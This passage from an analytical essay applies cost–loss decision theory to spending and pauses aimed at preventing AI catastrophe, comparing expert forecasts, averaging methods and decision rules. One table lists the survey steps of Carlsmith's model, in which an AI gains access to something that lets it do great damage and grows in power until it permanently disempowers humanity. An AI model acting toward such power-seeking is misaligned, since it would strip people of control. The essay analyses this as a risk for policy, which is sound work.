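Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, since people often become AI researchers because they believe that AI will change the world, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament gives this some support. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually concerned.

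Ignorance can also push estimates up. Titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He says 5% because he doesn't want to sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Other errors push estimates down. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. A candidate who gets through one stage is more likely to get through the next, so multiplying the chances made the result too low. People who break an AI catastrophe into a chain of steps can make the same mistake. People also tend to assume the future will resemble the present. The forecasters who gave the lowest risks in the tournament were the most surprised by AI's progress.

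*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of experts in which those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but it is equally possible that only worried people take the trouble to learn them.

It is also unclear what precautions the forecasters assumed. The cost–loss model needs the probability of the event if nobody protects against it. A forecaster may give a low probability because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI, and it would be a mistake to use that number as an argument against the restrictions it depends on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event whose organisers added the word "unimpeded" to their question. The audience's average estimate before the event was 50.5%, but people who attend a talk on extinction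 are not typical, and the wording was only one of several differences from the 2023 survey.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules reward exaggeration. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says zero and is wrong, so someone with a wide range of plausible values does best to report a number towards the top of it. More exactly, the best report is the mean of those values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the risk is 10%, and otherwise believes that it is 0.01%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 1%. A cost–loss user needs the mean, even if it looks inflated, because the expected loss includes the small chance that the risk is large.

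## The argument from weak forecasts to precaution on AI

Some people who want governments to act against AI catastrophe say that they don't need an accurate forecast to make their case. In the terms of the cost–loss model, their argument runs like this:

1. The loss L from an AI catastrophe would be very large compared with the cost C of protecting against it.
2. A protective measure would remove a known share e of the risk.
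3. The probability of catastrophe is above C/(eL).
4. A person can be confident of this without a skilful forecast.
5. Governments should therefore take the measure.

Shulman and Thornley come closest to making the whole argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They use standard cost–benefit analysis to show that the United States should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They rely on published estimates of the risks, but write that "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". Similarly, the Stanford economist Charles Jones does not think catastrophe is likely, but told Stanford's business school that even a 1% probability would justify economically large measures (Gilson 2026).

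None of them mentions meteorology, and nobody seems to have applied the weather model to AI catastrophe by name. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses it for the much smaller problem of whether to release an answer or send it for review. With a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%. *When should the fire alarm go off*, a forum post about "important risks in the future", derives nearly the same rule from scratch, using a sprinkler system as its example. One reader commented that the post formalised arguments people often make informally about existential risk.

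### What protection costs

C and L must be on the same scale to be compared. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares this with annual GDP per person of about $85,000, so a life is worth about 118 years of GDP per person. For 330 million Americans, L is about $3.3 quadrillion.

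Precautions against AI catastrophe range from paperwork to a halt in research, so no single α covers them all. A rule requiring developers to report accidents might cost $100 million (an invented figure), which is one part in 33 million of L. Spending 1% of GDP on safety for ten years would cost about $2.8 trillion, or 0.085% of L. At the expensive end, the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants the United States and China to pause frontier AI research temporarily, Semafor reported in July 2026.

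Nobody has a good estimate of what a pause would cost. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much economic benefit each unit of delay would forfeit and says he has not seen a great analysis. Bayesian Investor, who is worried about his own shares, estimates the financial cost in a blog post, *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026). He models a two-year international pause starting in 2028 and expects the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to fall by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion. He expects the loss to be $12.7 trillion a year later.

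He calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary". The fall ranges from 18.9% to 35.9% depending on how much of the economy relies on AI and how much of AI's value relies on training new models. The length of the pause makes little difference, since the fall is 27.5% for one year and 29.6% for four. Share prices are also a poor measure of what society would lose, because they leave out what customers would have gained from better AI. Taken at face value, $20 trillion is 0.6% of L.

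The cost of a pause is higher for anyone who expects AI to transform economic growth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human labour could raise growth rates tenfold or more, so pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Bayesian Investor's model puts the present value of lost AI revenue at $112 trillion, or 3.4% of L. Almost all of the loss comes after the pause ends, partly because he assumes that regulation would keep slowing progress.

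Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the lives that superintelligence could save as well as those it could end. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die eventually and a superintelligence might prevent that. His models suggest that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

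About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% as many people as a catastrophe that killed everyone. By this rough calculation, a one-year pause that removed a tenth of the risk of catastrophe would be worthwhile only if that risk were above 7.5%. If superintelligence would have saved only one in ten of the people who die each year, the threshold falls to 0.75%.

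Bostrom's result therefore also depends on a forecast of how many lives AI would save, which is at least as speculative as the forecast of catastrophe. He considers only people who already exist. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said a full judgement would have to include other considerations.

Counting future generations has the opposite effect, because it raises L and lowers the threshold. Shulman and Thornley decline to do this for government policy, because if the loss of all future people counts as overwhelming, a government should impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

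### How much risk the spending removes

Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that the measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans then works out as follows:

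1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure they cite, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to **$646 billion**.

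The measures are therefore worth their cost, and would be even if they cut the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Under less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is the weak part of the calculation because it is a judgement, not a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds resembling ours, and say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. AI has no historical record like the one they use for pandemics. Diseases about as damaging as COVID-19 have appeared roughly once a century and cost the United States about $16 trillion, and the pandemic measures are worthwhile on that basis alone.

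Jones asks how much to spend instead of whether a given package is worthwhile. In his main case, the one-off risk of extinction from AI over the next ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it is nearly always zero, because the risk is small or the spending ineffective.

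These shares are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 a person. The discrepancy seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures the value of life in years of income but the spending in decades of income. With both in years, no spending is worthwhile unless the risk over the decade is above about 2.4%. If people also value one future generation, as in one of Jones's variations, this threshold falls to about 0.8%.

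When Jones's paper became a book chapter, he kept its conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. He also makes a simpler argument that does not depend on the model. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. But that is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove very little of it.

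After the correction, Jones disagrees with Shulman and Thornley mainly about effectiveness, e. The $400 billion package is about 1.4% of one year's GDP. Shulman and Thornley expect it to remove about 5% of the risk, while Jones's main case implies that the same money would remove about 0.5%. The comparison is loose because their packages cover different dangers, and nobody has measured either figure. A tenfold difference in e changes the threshold as much as a tenfold difference in cost.

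Precautionary measures can also backfire. A pause that came too early might discredit a later one, and strict rules might push research towards less careful developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms and find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of advanced AI, but can raise or lower the risk that it ends in disaster, depending on the size of the market. In their model, policies such as merging developers or regulating their resources help only under some conditions.

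If effectiveness is uncertain but unrelated to the size of the risk, the user can put the average effectiveness into the formula. A measure with a 60% chance of removing 30% of the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by 20% removes 10% of the risk on average, so e is 0.1.

Multiplying the average probability of catastrophe by a measure's average effectiveness overstates its benefit if the measure works worst where the danger is greatest. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the measure would remove 2% of that risk. If it is easy, the chance is 0.2% and the measure would remove half of it. Multiplying the averages suggests that the measure cuts the risk by 2.6 percentage points, but the true average reduction is 0.25 points. A measure costing 1% of the loss would therefore appear worthwhile but cost four times the expected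 loss it prevented.

A measure's effectiveness, e, can also be used to correct a forecast that assumes the measure will be in place. If the forecast probability is P, the probability without the measure is P/(1 − e). The correction is small for a measure that removes a tenth of the risk, but if a set of measures removes nine-tenths, the risk without them is ten times the forecast.

To judge an AI law, a government needs to compare the risk with and without that law, and it can assume the companies' usual practices in both cases. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* doubted that "without precautions" has a clear meaning for AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect it, and an economist can describe emissions without climate policy. But AI companies make their systems more controllable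 as part of ordinary product development, so AI has no natural baseline. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, which goes too far, because a government can evaluate a particular law without that baseline.

### A measure with a 1% threshold

Suppose a measure costs 0.1% of the loss and removes a tenth of the risk. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above a threshold of 0.001/0.1, or 1%. For the United States, the measure would cost $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 a person, which is about 1.2% of GDP a year for ten years.

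The Forecasting Research Institute's two studies give four estimates of AI risk by 2100 to compare with it: 0.1% from the doubters, 0.38% from the superforecasters, 3% from the AI experts and 25% from the worried specialists. If the $3.3 trillion bought protection until 2100, only the AI experts and the worried specialists should support the spending.

But a ten-year programme protects for only ten years. Shulman and Thornley convert a risk over a century into a risk over a decade by assuming that the risk is the same in every decade. The table uses the same method for the 75 years to 2100, and adds a case in which half of the total risk falls in the decade of the programme.

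| Risk by 2100 | In one decade, if constant | In one decade, if half the risk falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013% | 0.05% |
| 0.38% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| 3% | 0.41% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 12.5% |

If the risk is constant, only the worried specialists should support the programme. The AI experts should join them if they think half the risk will come during those ten years. Their answer therefore depends on when they expect dangerous systems, which the 3% figure does not show. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away. A government that expected this could wait, provided it could still act in time later.

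A decade-long programme may also postpone a catastrophe instead of preventing it. If dangerous systems arrive ten years later and are no safer, the risk over the century is unchanged, and each person gains only ten years of life, which is worth less than the full $10 million.

The next table varies cost and effectiveness for measures that protect until 2100, so the original estimates apply.

| Cost, as a share of the loss | Cost to the United States | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Estimates that justify the measure |
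|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $33 billion | 10% | 0.01% | All four |
| 0.1% | $3.3 trillion | 50% | 0.2% | 0.38%, 3%, 25% |
| 0.1% | $3.3 trillion | 10% | 1% | 3%, 25% |
| 0.1% | $3.3 trillion | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 1% | $33 trillion | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 3% | $99 trillion | 10% | 30% | None |

The doubters' and the worried specialists' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 250, yet both groups should accept a $33 billion measure that removes a tenth of the risk and reject a $99 trillion measure that removes the same share. Their disagreement affects the decision only for measures whose threshold lies between 0.1% and 25%. Showing that a $3.3 trillion programme removes half of the risk instead of a hundredth would change more decisions than persuading the superforecasters to accept the experts' 3%.

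Some proposals fall well outside the disputed range. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance. By their figures, the research pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.0015 percentage points. They take their AI risk estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it at 10% over a century, or about 1% a decade, so the research would have to remove about one part in 700 of the risk. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would have to remove about 3%. Both reductions seem modest, although badly spent money could still fail to reduce the risk at all.

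### Whether the forecast needs skill

The claim that a forecast need not be skilful is true in one sense. A government can follow the rule without being able to tell dangerous years from safe ones, just as the raisin grower can follow it with the same 5% chance of rain every day.

But the probability has to be on the correct side of the threshold. The grower's 5% came from rain records, while the AI experts' 3% came from judgements that nobody can check. It therefore matters how wrong the 3% could be before the decision changed. For the $33 billion measure, with a threshold of 0.01%, it could be 300 times too high and the measure would still be worthwhile. For the measure with a 1% threshold, it could be only three times too high. Because answers to this question differ by factors of hundreds, an estimate based on judgement alone can support the first decision but not the second.

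Even the wide margin will not persuade everyone, because some participants in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at around one in a million. At that probability, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth no more than about $330 million to the United States. An advocate who says that the probability "only" has to exceed some low threshold still has to give a reason for rejecting the one-in-a-million estimate. The size of the loss is not such a reason, because the threshold already accounts for it.

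### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such probabilities should not guide policy, whether they are above or below a threshold. Their main objection is about legitimacy. They say that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who restricts something has to give reasons, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide any. This matters more when the burden falls mostly on some people. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would require companies and users who benefit from those models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger.

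Narayanan and Kapoor also think that officials misread the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. A threshold would partly solve this problem, because an official could use it to judge what a probability of 15% would justify. But officials would have to work out the cost and effectiveness of each measure, and most people who quote such probabilities do not.

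Narayanan and Kapoor's third worry is Pascal's wager. Some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent all future lives. Shulman and Thornley share this worry, so they count only people now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this response and argue that billions of lives are enough to raise the same problem, because even a 1% risk would push governments towards drastic steps such as stopping AI development.

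If the possible loss is finite, a 1% risk of it can justify a large research budget without justifying a pause in AI development. A two-year pause that costs 0.6% of the loss is worthwhile only if it removes at least 60% of the risk. If the pause costs 3.4% of the loss, even removing the entire risk would not justify it. People who think a pause would be cheap, or who give heavy weight to future generations, will reach a different answer, but they have to defend those views as well as the probability.

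A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, in a reply written in a personal capacity, points out that people who refuse to state probabilities make forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the risk as possibly "negligible" and say that restrictions would probably increase it, but they don't say by how much. A number would let others see exactly where they disagree.

She gives the example of two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10%. A huge AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The doubter, who had thought such an attack only 1% likely, raises their estimate to one in a thousand, while the worried person, who had expected it, barely changes theirs. The doubter's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the estimate to one in a thousand implies a starting estimate of at least one in 100,000,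 ten times what the doubter gave. This slip helps her case, because people can catch this kind of inconsistency only if they state their probabilities rather than saying "very unlikely".

She also cites Metaculus's record before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The forecasters' combined probability of an invasion was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, when some commentators were still saying it would not happen. This shows that a crowd can give a clearer signal than the press on a unique event, but it is one case, and wars have many precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in geopolitics and for AI milestones such as test scores and economic effects. The Ukraine forecasts do not answer their point that nobody can check forecasts of extinction.

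Her most practical suggestion is that policymakers should focus less on the exact spread of estimates and more on which events would precede a catastrophe and how much risk they are willing to accept. Setting an acceptable level of risk is another way of choosing a threshold.

### Who has to prove what

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high. Another reader made the opposite complaint, that the cost of restricting AI is just as uncertain and might be enormous.

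Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify the estimates used to support those limits. They admit that there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because campaigners use high estimates to argue for restrictions. They say low estimates would need the same scrutiny if someone used them that way.

This reverses the strong precautionary principle by placing the burden on people who want to restrict an activity instead of on those who want to carry it out. Either rule settles the matter when the evidence is poor, but the cost–loss model supports neither, because it treats acting and not acting alike and picks whichever costs less on average. The presumption in favour of freedom is familiar when the person who takes a risk also bears it. It is harder to defend for AI, since a catastrophe would also kill people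 who had no part in building the AI and no chance to object.

Both sides can avoid the dispute for measures that are useful for other reasons. If a measure brings a benefit B whether or not there is any danger of catastrophe, its threshold becomes:

**p > (C − B)/(eL)**

When B is at least as large as C, the measure is worthwhile at any probability, including zero. When B covers nine-tenths of the cost, the measure with a 1% threshold needs a probability of only 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures are worthwhile at any probability, because the benefits of preventing ordinary pandemics would cover their cost. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such policies exist for AI too, but they leave naming them to a later essay. A duty to report accidents or stronger security at AI companies might qualify, because both would also help against fraud, hacking and faulty products. A pause would bring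 much less benefit if the risk is negligible, so its supporters still have to argue that the probability is high enough to justify it.

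## Deciding when the calibration is unknown

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's two studies range from 0.1% to 25%, and no track record shows which to trust. When a measure's threshold lies inside that range, a decision-maker must either turn the range into one probability or use a rule that takes the whole range as input.

### Averaging the estimates

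The first approach suits someone who can say how much they trust each estimate. Suppose a user gives weight w₁ to the possibility that the true probability is p₁, weight w₂ to p₂ and so on, with the weights adding up to 1. Leaving the loss unprotected then costs, on average:

w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L + … = p̄L

p̄ is the arithmetic mean of the estimates, weighted by trust. Protecting costs C whichever estimate is right, so the user should protect when p̄ > α. The spread of the estimates doesn't matter, because expected expense is linear in p. Risk aversion changes the threshold, but the spread still doesn't matter, because expected utility is also linear in p.

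A measure that costs 0.5% of the loss and removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 5%. It costs $5 for every $1,000 at stake. The table shows what it prevents under each of the four estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's studies.

| Risk of catastrophe | Average loss prevented | Gain or waste |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | −$4.90 |
| 0.38% | $0.38 | −$4.62 |
| 3% | $3.00 | −$2.00 |
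| 25% | $25.00 | +$20.00 |

A user who trusts the four estimates equally should take the measure, even though it wastes money under three of them, because it prevents $7.12 of losses on average and costs $5. The mean estimate is 7.1%, which is above the threshold, but the median is only 1.7%. A user who went by the median would refuse the measure and be $2.12 worse off on average.

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate, which supplies 88% of it here. If the user halved the weight on the 25% estimate and divided the remaining weight equally among the other estimates, the mean would fall to 4.1% and the measure would no longer be worthwhile. Averaging therefore moves the disagreement from the probability to the weights, and nobody has a track record for setting those either.

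The spread does matter if the user can learn more before deciding. Someone who could find out which of the four estimates was right would take the measure only in the last case, and would save $5 on average instead of $2.12.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, shows how far the choice of average can change the answer. Bates, who has a background in health economics, argues that the average estimate hides a high chance that the risk is very low. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest that invited people to change the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's mind about AI, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

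Bates used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six steps must all happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. In a survey of online communities interested in AI risk, 42 people gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The starting point is the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.

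| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gains access to something that lets it do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
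| All six | 18.7% |

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and Bates gave their average as 1.6%.

The results are low because the answers are multiplied, so one sceptical answer anywhere in the chain is enough to make the product small. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. If the fifth answer is 10%, the product falls to 1.3%, and a sixth answer cannot raise it, even at 100%.

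The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, found by multiplying the odds together and taking a root. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 probabilities is 9.65%. Readers disagreed about which one a decision-maker should use.

If the simulated results are possible states of the world, the cost–loss model shows that the right summary is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Suppose an engineer looks after 100 bridges. On a winter night, half have a 2% chance of icing over and half have a 50% chance, but the engineer can't tell which are which. On average, 26 bridges will freeze, so the mean probability is 26%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 12.5%. An engineer with a cost–loss ratio of 0.2 who relied on it would leave all the bridges unsalted, and on average would lose more money than by salting them all.

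The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. But Bates treats the simulated results as worlds we might be living in, and averaging over those requires the arithmetic mean. Bates considers the choice debatable and less important than the shape of the distribution.

The method also mixes one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second. This lowers the mean if people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. For example, if one respondent says 20% at every step of a three-step model and another says 90%, their own totals are 0.8% and 72.9%, with a mean of 36.9%. Mixing their answers lowers the mean to 16.6%. In response to readers, Bates checked the survey for this effect by multiplying each person's six answers together before averaging.

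| How the 42 people's answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Mix answers between people, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers between people, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, arithmetic mean | about 17.3% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ask directly for the overall risk, then average | 23.2% |

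A user who trusts the 42 people equally and wants to know whether p is above α should use the 17.3%, which is about ten times the essay's headline figure. It is still only an average of what volunteers from these communities believe.

Bates's argument for research holds despite the dispute. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is very valuable to learn which, as it was for the user with the $5 measure.

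### Three rules for a range

Some decision-makers cannot assign weights, or do not want to defend them in public. They can still say that p lies between a and b, and three rules are common for acting on such a range. The derivations below assume complete protection, but they also hold for partial protection if C/(eL) replaces α.

One rule is to act only if the lower end of the probability range, a, is above the threshold α. If protecting has the lower expected cost at a, it also does at every higher probability, so it is worthwhile across the whole range. When α falls inside the range, protecting is worthwhile at some of the estimated probabilities but not at others, and a user of this rule does nothing.

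This lets whoever has the lowest estimate veto action. It also means that people do less when they know less, since ignorance widens the range and lowers its bottom end.

**Acting when the midpoint is above the threshold ((a + b)/2 > α)** minimises the largest possible regret, which is the extra expense of a choice compared with the best choice for the true p. As with miscalibration, a wrong choice adds an expense of |p − α| × L. The largest regret from protecting is (α − a)L, when p is a, and the largest regret from not protecting is (b − α)L, when p is b. Protecting has the smaller maximum regret when α − a < b − α, which rearranges to (a + b)/2 > α.

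When a range spans several orders of magnitude, its midpoint is close to half of the upper end. Cutting the lower end of our range from 0.1% to one in a billion would reduce the midpoint only from 12.55% to 12.5%.

Minimising maximum regret can also make a choice depend on an option that the user rejects. Suppose p is between 0 and 50%, the loss is £100 and protecting costs £20. The maximum regret is £20 for protecting, if p is 0, and £30 for doing nothing, if p is 50%, so the user protects. Now add a gamble that would earn £15 if p is 0 and cost £80 if p is 50%. Its maximum regret is £60, so the user rejects it. But it raises the maximum regret of protecting to £35, because the user might have earned £15 instead of spending £20. The maximum regret of doing nothing is still £30, so the user now does nothing.

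**Acting if the upper end is above the threshold (b > α)** minimises the worst expected expense. This expense is C if the user protects and bL if not, so protecting is better when b > α. The maximin rule described earlier, which ignores probability, is the extreme case b = 1.

If the user acts on the highest available probability estimate, whoever gives that estimate controls the decision. In Pascal's mugging, a mugger who could not get the wallet by promising a larger reward could get it by finding one person who believes him. The rule also gives no guidance when the precaution might itself cause a catastrophe, because the highest estimates are then alarming whether or not the user takes it.

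Under the first rule, the user acts only if every estimate supports acting, while under the third, the user acts unless every estimate supports not acting. Choosing between them is therefore another form of the dispute about who bears the burden of proof.

The table applies the rules to the range from 0.1% to 25%, using measures that remove a tenth of the risk until 2100.

| Cost to the United States | Threshold | Lower end (0.1%) | Midpoint (12.55%) | Upper end (25%) |
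|---|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 0.01% | Act | Act | Act |
| $3.3 trillion | 1% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| $33 trillion | 10% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| $66 trillion | 20% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| $99 trillion | 30% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

The possible regrets for the $3.3 trillion measure are very unequal. Taking it wastes about $3 trillion if the doubters are right, while refusing it forgoes about $79 trillion if the worried specialists are right.

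The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951, which is to choose how much weight w to put on the worse end of the range. The user then acts if a + w(b − a) > α. The three rules correspond to weights of 0, ½ and 1. This is more useful the other way round, as a way of finding the weight at which the decision changes:

**w = (α − a)/(b − a)**

For the $3.3 trillion measure, w is 3.6%, so someone who gives the worried specialists more weight than that, and the doubters the rest, should support it. For the $33 trillion measure, w is 40%. Few people could justify a precise weight, but many could say whether theirs is above 3.6%.

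These rules take the ends of the range as given and don't determine whose estimates belong in it. The ends used here are the medians of two small groups, but individual estimates run from zero to Yampolskiy's 99%. With that range, a user of the lower-end rule would never act, a user of the upper-end rule would accept any measure with a threshold below 99%, and the midpoint would be 49.5%.

### Belief and Plausibility

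A single probability can hide whether the person stating it has a lot of evidence or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number, adapting an approach that the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side certainly has a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6.
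- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two sides certainly have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- The probability, judged from the sides already seen, is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6 for the die, measures ignorance. Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The assessment for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so ignorance has no effect on it.

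People can therefore state the same probability for very different reasons. The worried specialists' 25% might be [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who thinks they know the odds, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who has hardly any evidence either way. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn also shows that the worried specialists and the doubters could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, and still state probabilities 250 times apart if they disagreed only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the two groups these questions, so it is unclear which description fits them.

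Lohn then combines the views of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If each is certain about the remainder, and so 85% and 80% confident that it will not happen, the calculation is:

1. Both experts support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
2. Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
3. They contradict each other in the remaining cases: 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29.

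The two standard methods differ in how they treat the contradiction. Under Yager's rule it counts as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32. Under Dempster's rule the analyst discards it and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042.

The results change again if the experts meant that they did not know about the other 85% and 80%, or if the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable and counts the remaining 70% as ignorance.

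| Reading of the experts' 15% and 20% | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

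The 0.042 is also what Bayes' rule gives if the event had a 50% chance before either expert spoke. From that starting point, a 15% forecast is strong evidence against a catastrophe, and two such forecasts are stronger still. If the starting point were 10%, the same two forecasts would both be evidence for a catastrophe and would combine to 28%. For rare disasters, an unstated 50% starting point can therefore push the answer in the wrong direction. Lohn describes logarithmic pooling, a different technique for experts who have read the same evidence, which gives a result between their two views.

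The proposal does not include a rule for when to act. A user could treat Belief and Plausibility as the two ends of a range and apply any of the three rules, but Lohn warns that this reading can fail when the evidence conflicts. Even where it holds, a lack of evidence alone can determine the decision. For the expert with almost no evidence, the range runs from 0.1% to 99.7%. The midpoint is about 50%, which would justify nearly any measure, while a user of the lower-end rule would do nothing. Lohn expects that the method may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" for AI and so encourage stronger action.

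He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are guesses, like the probabilities they would accompany, and that people have had less practice making them. The main benefit is that asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe can show where they disagree and what evidence might change their minds.

### Thresholds that someone can test

Since the probability of catastrophe cannot be checked, many people would tie decisions to something that can. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three kinds of trigger for safety measures at AI companies:

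- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties above 10²⁵ operations.
- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

Other industries use risk thresholds directly. American aviation regulators allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the cost–loss rule, under which a user stops as soon as the cost exceeds the benefit.

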